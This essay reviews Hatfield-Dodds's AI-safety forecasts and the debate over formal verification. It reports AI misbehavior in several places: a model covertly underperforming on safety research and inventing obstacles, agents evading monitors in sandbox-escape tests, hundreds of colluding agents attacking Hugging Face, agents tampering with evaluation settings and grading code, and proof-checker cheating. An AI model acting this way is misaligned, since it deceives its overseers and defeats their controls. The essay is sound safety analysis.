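Evidence on how well alignment training generalizes is mixed, and most of it comes from Hatfield-Dodds's employer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Neither source tested Hatfield-Dodds's claim that alignment generalizes "at least as well" as capabilities. Still, the claim now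 looks too optimistic as a general rule, and the choice of training material seems to matter a great deal.

Later evidence gives less support to his confidence about supervising a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. Strong supervision of the intermediate steps may still be feasible where models write them down, but models are writing down fewer of the important steps.

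OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, described a failure that monitors mostly missed. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as capabilities research, but only about 10 percent on matched tasks presented as safety research, and it didn't disclose the difference. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. The comparison works much like a property-based test, where the property is that a task's stated purpose shouldn't change the quality of the work. This well-chosen test exposed the problem, but someone had to suspect the problem before they could test for it.

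Hatfield-Dodds also expected that if a major lab saw something that really scared it, the others would agree to stop advancing capabilities until someone had investigated thoroughly. He thought this might gain 6 to 24 months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

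The labs did not agree on a pause. Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks by November 18, and OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that autumn. Some labs responded in smaller ways. SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August, citing security incidents that involved its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave outside evaluators closer access.

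On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the size of AI's risks depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. This was one company acting more than four months after the break-in, and holding back a release is a smaller step than halting work on capabilities. Hatfield-Dodds's prediction depended on a lab being "really" scared, so one could say the condition wasn't met. But if 700 agents attacking another company don't meet it, the prediction is not very reassuring. He had already lowered some related hopes, writing in his 2026 comment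 that the world had mostly fallen short of what he'd hoped for from governments in 2023 and 2024, and that several competing developers had made only minimal safety commitments.

### Whether high-reliability engineering carries over to AGI

Engineers in fields such as aviation and spaceflight also rely on tests, redundancy and explicit arguments for safety, and they emphasize safety culture, the habits that make an organization careful. Hatfield-Dodds has said little in public about safety culture. The closest he has come is a 2024 remark that he runs introductory courses on AGI safety for Anthropic employees. Other people have argued directly about whether the older fields' methods apply to AI.

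Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, with specific behaviors and error tolerances for each area of use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). His colleagues at the firm had built a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's corona.

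Those colleagues knew exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they tested whether measurements matched the predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something nobody had thought of. Byrnes doubts that anyone can do this for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist, and an AGI would be valuable because it could come up with such ideas.

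Byrnes argues that a capable AGI told only what it must not do, such as break the law, will find loopholes if it follows the rules to the letter. If it follows their spirit, a 300-page list is no better than "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to guarantee obedience to either. Byrnes still considers the old methods necessary, because AGIs with a chance to seize power have to behave well the first time, as the probe had to work the first time. Byrnes regards deep understanding checked by tests as the bare minimum for that.

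By this standard, the forecasts from scaling laws are the most promising part of Hatfield-Dodds's advice, because they give testers a number to compare with the result. But the forecasts predict a score without explaining what produces it, so they are little help once conditions change. Byrnes similarly points out that a car that works 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain.

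Some replies were closer to Achiam's view. One commenter pointed out that labs already write long specifications for chatbots and keep extending them, which makes it hard to persuade people that AGI will be different. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer whose book *Engineering a Safer World* Achiam had also recommended, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Engineers who use her methods specify unacceptable outcomes and the states that could lead to them, and leave the rest unspecified.

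*Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* (2026), an essay on Leveson's book, applies the approach to AI and points out that an AI agent, unlike a bridge, can interfere with the people and systems that are supposed to control it, for example by faking the logs its operators read. A single agent could then disable several safeguards that looked independent. OpenAI has already seen a small case of such interference. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), it said that on July 19 five of its agents had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

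## The 2024 talk on formal verification and the replies to it

By 2024, some prominent AI researchers wanted to base AI safety on the kind of proof that Hatfield-Dodds doubted. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper. He declined their offer of co-authorship because he found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification" and too dismissive of other approaches.

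That October, Hatfield-Dodds set out his objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a short talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. He began by saying that he quite liked formal verification and wanted to keep it in a portfolio of approaches, but he complained that many papers "substantially over-claim" what it can do.

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, came across the talk in early 2025. He answered it point by point in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a post by another co-author, Nora Ammann. He thought formal methods were underrated.

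### Four levels and the gaps between them

Hatfield-Dodds built the talk on his four levels: properties, specification, implementation and reality. For example, one property of a hospital painkiller pump is that it never delivers more than 5 milliliters in an hour. The specification gives the correct flow for every setting and sensor reading, the implementation is the pump's code, and reality is the drug entering a patient.

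A specification can guarantee the property and still be wrong, for instance if it lets the pump deliver nothing. Code can also depart from the specification through an ordinary bug. Formal verification is best at preventing this second problem, though it takes a lot of work. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wrote that it took "gargantuan effort" for people to produce whole operating systems with proofs, such as the seL4 microkernel. Finally, even perfect code can't help if a valve sticks or a nurse loads the wrong drug.

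Andrew Dickson, who published a long critique of provable safety on LessWrong in 2024, illustrated the last gap with the Perseverance rover. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check part of the computer system that helped land it on Mars. The tool could rule out design errors in that system, but not a defective transistor or a problem with the landing itself. Dickson noted that about half of all Mars missions had failed, and cited an analysis that attributed roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40.

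### Proofs about weights and proofs about actions

Hatfield-Dodds argued first that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also repeated the floating-point objection from his 2021 prize.

Omohundro agreed that verifying the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, probably wasn't practical. He proposed a gatekeeper instead. Somebody writes a problem and its safety requirements in a formal language. The AI, even if nobody understands how it works, has to return a solution and a proof that the solution meets the requirements. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid.

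This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to read the one it is given. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is written in 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to inspect.

Omohundro's gatekeeper is a good answer to the first argument, and the idea predates the talk. The 2023 paper proposed requiring inscrutable AI systems to prove that their recommended actions were safe. But the gatekeeper is only as good as the requirements it enforces and the model it uses to predict what an action will do.

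Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro had argued about weights before. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed projects for the field, including a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds on their behavior. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce such a library with non-trivial bounds, partly because the graphics chips that run these models don't always give identical results. Omohundro didn't want to bet, but replied that a proof only needs to give an interval certain to contain the result, not the exact result.

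Such intervals can become uselessly wide. If a program computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated. It combines the worst cases, 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and returns the interval from −1 to 1. In a large network, this excess width can build up from layer to layer. Omohundro acknowledged the problem and said that better methods track how quantities are related, but he conceded that bounding a transformer might not be a fruitful approach.

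He also thought Hatfield-Dodds had the logic backwards. He argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe and that a powerful AI will find the flaw, not that proofs make safety easy. Tegmark and Omohundro support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, somebody must be able to violate any safety property that has no proof.

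That is reasonable for a fully specified computer program, but it doesn't mean anybody can find the proof. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 (about 10^90) states, and the only proof might have to check every one. The argument also assumes that the axioms describe the actual machine, including whatever an attacker could do to its hardware.

### World models and threat modelling

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want can take several forms. A simple one, for an action a and a set M of world models, is

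for every m in M, P_m(harm | a) ≤ ε

where P_m is the probability according to model m and ε is the largest risk that society will accept. Using a set of models allows for uncertainty about which one is right.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. For the pump, one threat is an overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point, which a second nurse could catch by checking the setting. A threat model takes much less work than a formal one and can easily include the nurse. Its weakness is that people can overlook a threat, and no checker will detect the omission.

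Omohundro replied that every engineering discipline copes with a complicated world by simplifying it. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. Security also needs a model of the attacker. Proofs about the software are enough if an attacker can reach a system only through its digital channels. Defending against physical attacks requires a model of the device.

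He is right that a model needn't be complete to be useful. However, engineers trust their simplified models because they have tested them in conditions like those they design for, and an attacker can look for conditions that nobody tested. Omohundro himself gave an example in an earlier discussion. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but these fail if somebody tampers with the beams during manufacture. He concluded that the formal models should cover such vulnerabilities too. Deciding which ones to cover requires the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

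In a more technical defense, Ammann argued that a world model can be a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Such a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough for a proof if the danger starts at 60. She also proposed monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a more cautious controller if events depart from the model. Guarantees could cover short periods, with the system shutting down or moving to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

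Hatfield-Dodds answered that it was "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations were feasible. The dispute is about the word "useful", because a model in which anything can happen is always sound but can't be used to prove anything, while a model narrow enough to permit useful work might leave out the event that matters. Another commenter raised a much harder case than temperature, asking Ammann how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a gatekeeper would need to stop an AI from manipulating people.

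He also called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is unfair to Ammann, because her guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring is a way to check that. Monitoring does come too late for irreversible harm.

Dickson made a related mistake in saying that advocates mostly expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe objected that the goal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a quantified limit on risk, which need not be zero. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, which discusses AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

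Dalrymple and colleagues were more convincing when they criticized reliance on tests. They noted that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Even so, their example of a self-driving car slightly overstates what testing can establish. They wrote that if the car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37 percent chance of covering the distance safely, the same as the chance that Hypothesis misses a bug triggered by one in a hundred inputs. A million safe miles gives 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million miles, and only for similar roads and drivers.

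### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Hatfield-Dodds gave the example of the machines that laboratories use to make DNA. He said that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these machines to verify formally that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thought this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists can't yet account for all the DNA and RNA in the human body. Dickson noted that in 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

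Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. They assumed a whitelist of approved sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and the machine would only have to reject any sequence that wasn't on it.

The relevant passage in the 2023 paper describes how provable safety could stop a terrorist group from making a virus. An AI that designs biological molecules "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". The passage does not mention a whitelist.

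Hatfield-Dodds therefore applied the phrase "safe for humans" to the wrong machine, but he was right that the paper called for such proofs. Omohundro's denial is hard to reconcile with the paper's wording about the design AI. His account is more plausible for the synthesis machines, because the paper also describes hardware that checks a cryptographic signature before it acts, and a board could sign the sequences it approves. However, a reader in 2024 could not have known that this was the plan.

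The whitelist is a much better proposal than the one in the paper. It leaves the biological question to the board, so the machine only has to compare a sequence with a list, and engineers could realistically try to prove that it does so correctly. But there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible DNA sequences just 50 letters long, so the board could approve hardly any of them in advance, and scientists often need new ones. Somebody might also order several approved pieces and join them into something dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds had already suggested a biology lab as an exercise for advocates of formal specifications, who would try to block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis.

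### Tools, agents and a loop

Some advocates want to use AI mainly to write verified software and tools, instead of building AI with general abilities. Hatfield-Dodds was broadly in favor of the software but didn't think it could replace work on AI safety. He expected hand-written or AI-written programs to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using learned models for those tasks and would still have to deal with the risks.

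Tegmark and Omohundro had anticipated this objection. They argued that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that a network has no special advantage once trained. In principle, an AI could extract what the network knows and rewrite it as ordinary code that is just as fast and much easier to verify. But they acknowledged that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to put all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method would become available only after the systems it was supposed to make safe. As an alternative, they proposed having a second AI study the first one's network. Nobody has yet turned a large language model into a conventional program that performs equally well, so the claim that nothing would be lost is unproven.

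Hatfield-Dodds also thought that a world with only "tool AI", which answers questions but doesn't act by itself, would be unstable. Somebody could ask such a tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. A short program could then send the commands to the robot, report the result back to the tool, and ask for the next action. He called this "a trivial for-loop" and said it was the only difference between a tool and an agent.

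Omohundro replied that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns only solutions with proofs can still solve any problem people want solved. He didn't want to eliminate machine learning. On the loop, he said that his own work was about how easily tools can be turned into agents, and that gatekeepers were the remedy. If the robot accepts only commands with a valid proof of safety, the loop can't make it do anything else.

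That works for robots with gatekeepers, but somebody could still connect the loop to an ordinary robot or an email account. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a worldwide standard under which powerful hardware would run only software that carries a proof of compliance. Omohundro worried that even models small enough for a phone might soon be able to cause harm, which would make such a standard much harder to enforce. Many everyday requests, such as sending a tactful reply to an angry customer, also have no formal statement, so it's unclear what theorem an AI should prove before acting on them.

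### A bet on an unpickable lock

In his 2025 comments, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates described guaranteed safe AI as suited to "well-understood closed domains" when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when arguing for its importance. He admitted that the two claims often came from different people. He also called the approach "vaporware". One reply said this was unfair to an approach whose main paper was less than a year old, and pointed out that ARIA, a British research funding agency, was paying for projects that would test it. Another commenter, who worked on guaranteed safe AI, mostly agreed with the talk. This commenter thought the approach would supply a few imperfect layers of protection, and conceded that this made "guaranteed" a misnomer.

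One of the projects in *Provably Safe AI* was a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds saw this as a test of the approach, calling it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He bet Ben Goldhaber, the post's other author, $10,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't work. At those odds, the bet was worthwhile only if he was more than about 91 percent sure of winning.

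Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of December 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design and made at least three copies of the lock. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If somebody does this in time, experts can study the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. He wins if they succeed, and Goldhaber wins if there are credible attempts and all of them fail.

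A lock is far simpler than a hospital or a human body, but a proof about one would still have to describe metal, wear and the ways somebody might tamper with it. Even defining picking was difficult. One commenter asked whether a custom-built device that did something no locksmith would expect should count. Another thought that finding a good definition was a large part of the challenge, and that an arbiter should judge it later.

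### What cheaper proofs have changed

Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing verified software into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two "the really hard steps" and wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. The following year, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to reach PhD level at proving theorems within about two years.

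AI has done at least that well. On September 8, 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof established that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof is correct about the equations, but real water never moves infinitely fast. The equations treat water as perfectly continuous, but it is made of molecules, so they must stop describing it before speeds become infinite.

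Verified software has also become easier to produce. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described how a colleague had used Claude to write a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. It came with a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. Hatfield-Dodds recommends this round-trip property to beginners, and here it was proved for all the inputs the theorem covers, not just tested on a sample. A program that returned its input unchanged would also have this property, so somebody still has to state what else a compression library should do.

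As provers improve, checkers also need to be more reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AGI can't prove an incorrect theorem, but this assumes that the checker has no bugs. In 2026 somebody used a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, to produce a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Reviewers could easily see that it was fake. Two specialists then bet $256 on LessWrong over whether an AI-written proof would fool people for longer within the next year. For the "yes" side to win, the proof has to pass an automated comparison with the statement it is supposed to prove, and experienced Lean programmers have to discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw.

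The specialist who expects this to happen argued that AI companies will train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. The other specialist also expects cheating but thinks it will be easy to expose, because Lean lets people examine a proof in many ways. For example, Lean rejects the faulty definition behind the fake disproof when someone writes it back out as ordinary source code. Because this kind of flaw is in software, people can at least fix it or run a second, independent checker.

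The bet also counts proofs of subtly wrong statements. A second checker would accept these proofs too, because they are valid and the mistake is in what somebody asked the AI to prove. An AI can help look for such mistakes, but finding out whether a new DNA sequence is harmless, or whether a lock resists a tool nobody has built yet, still requires experiments.
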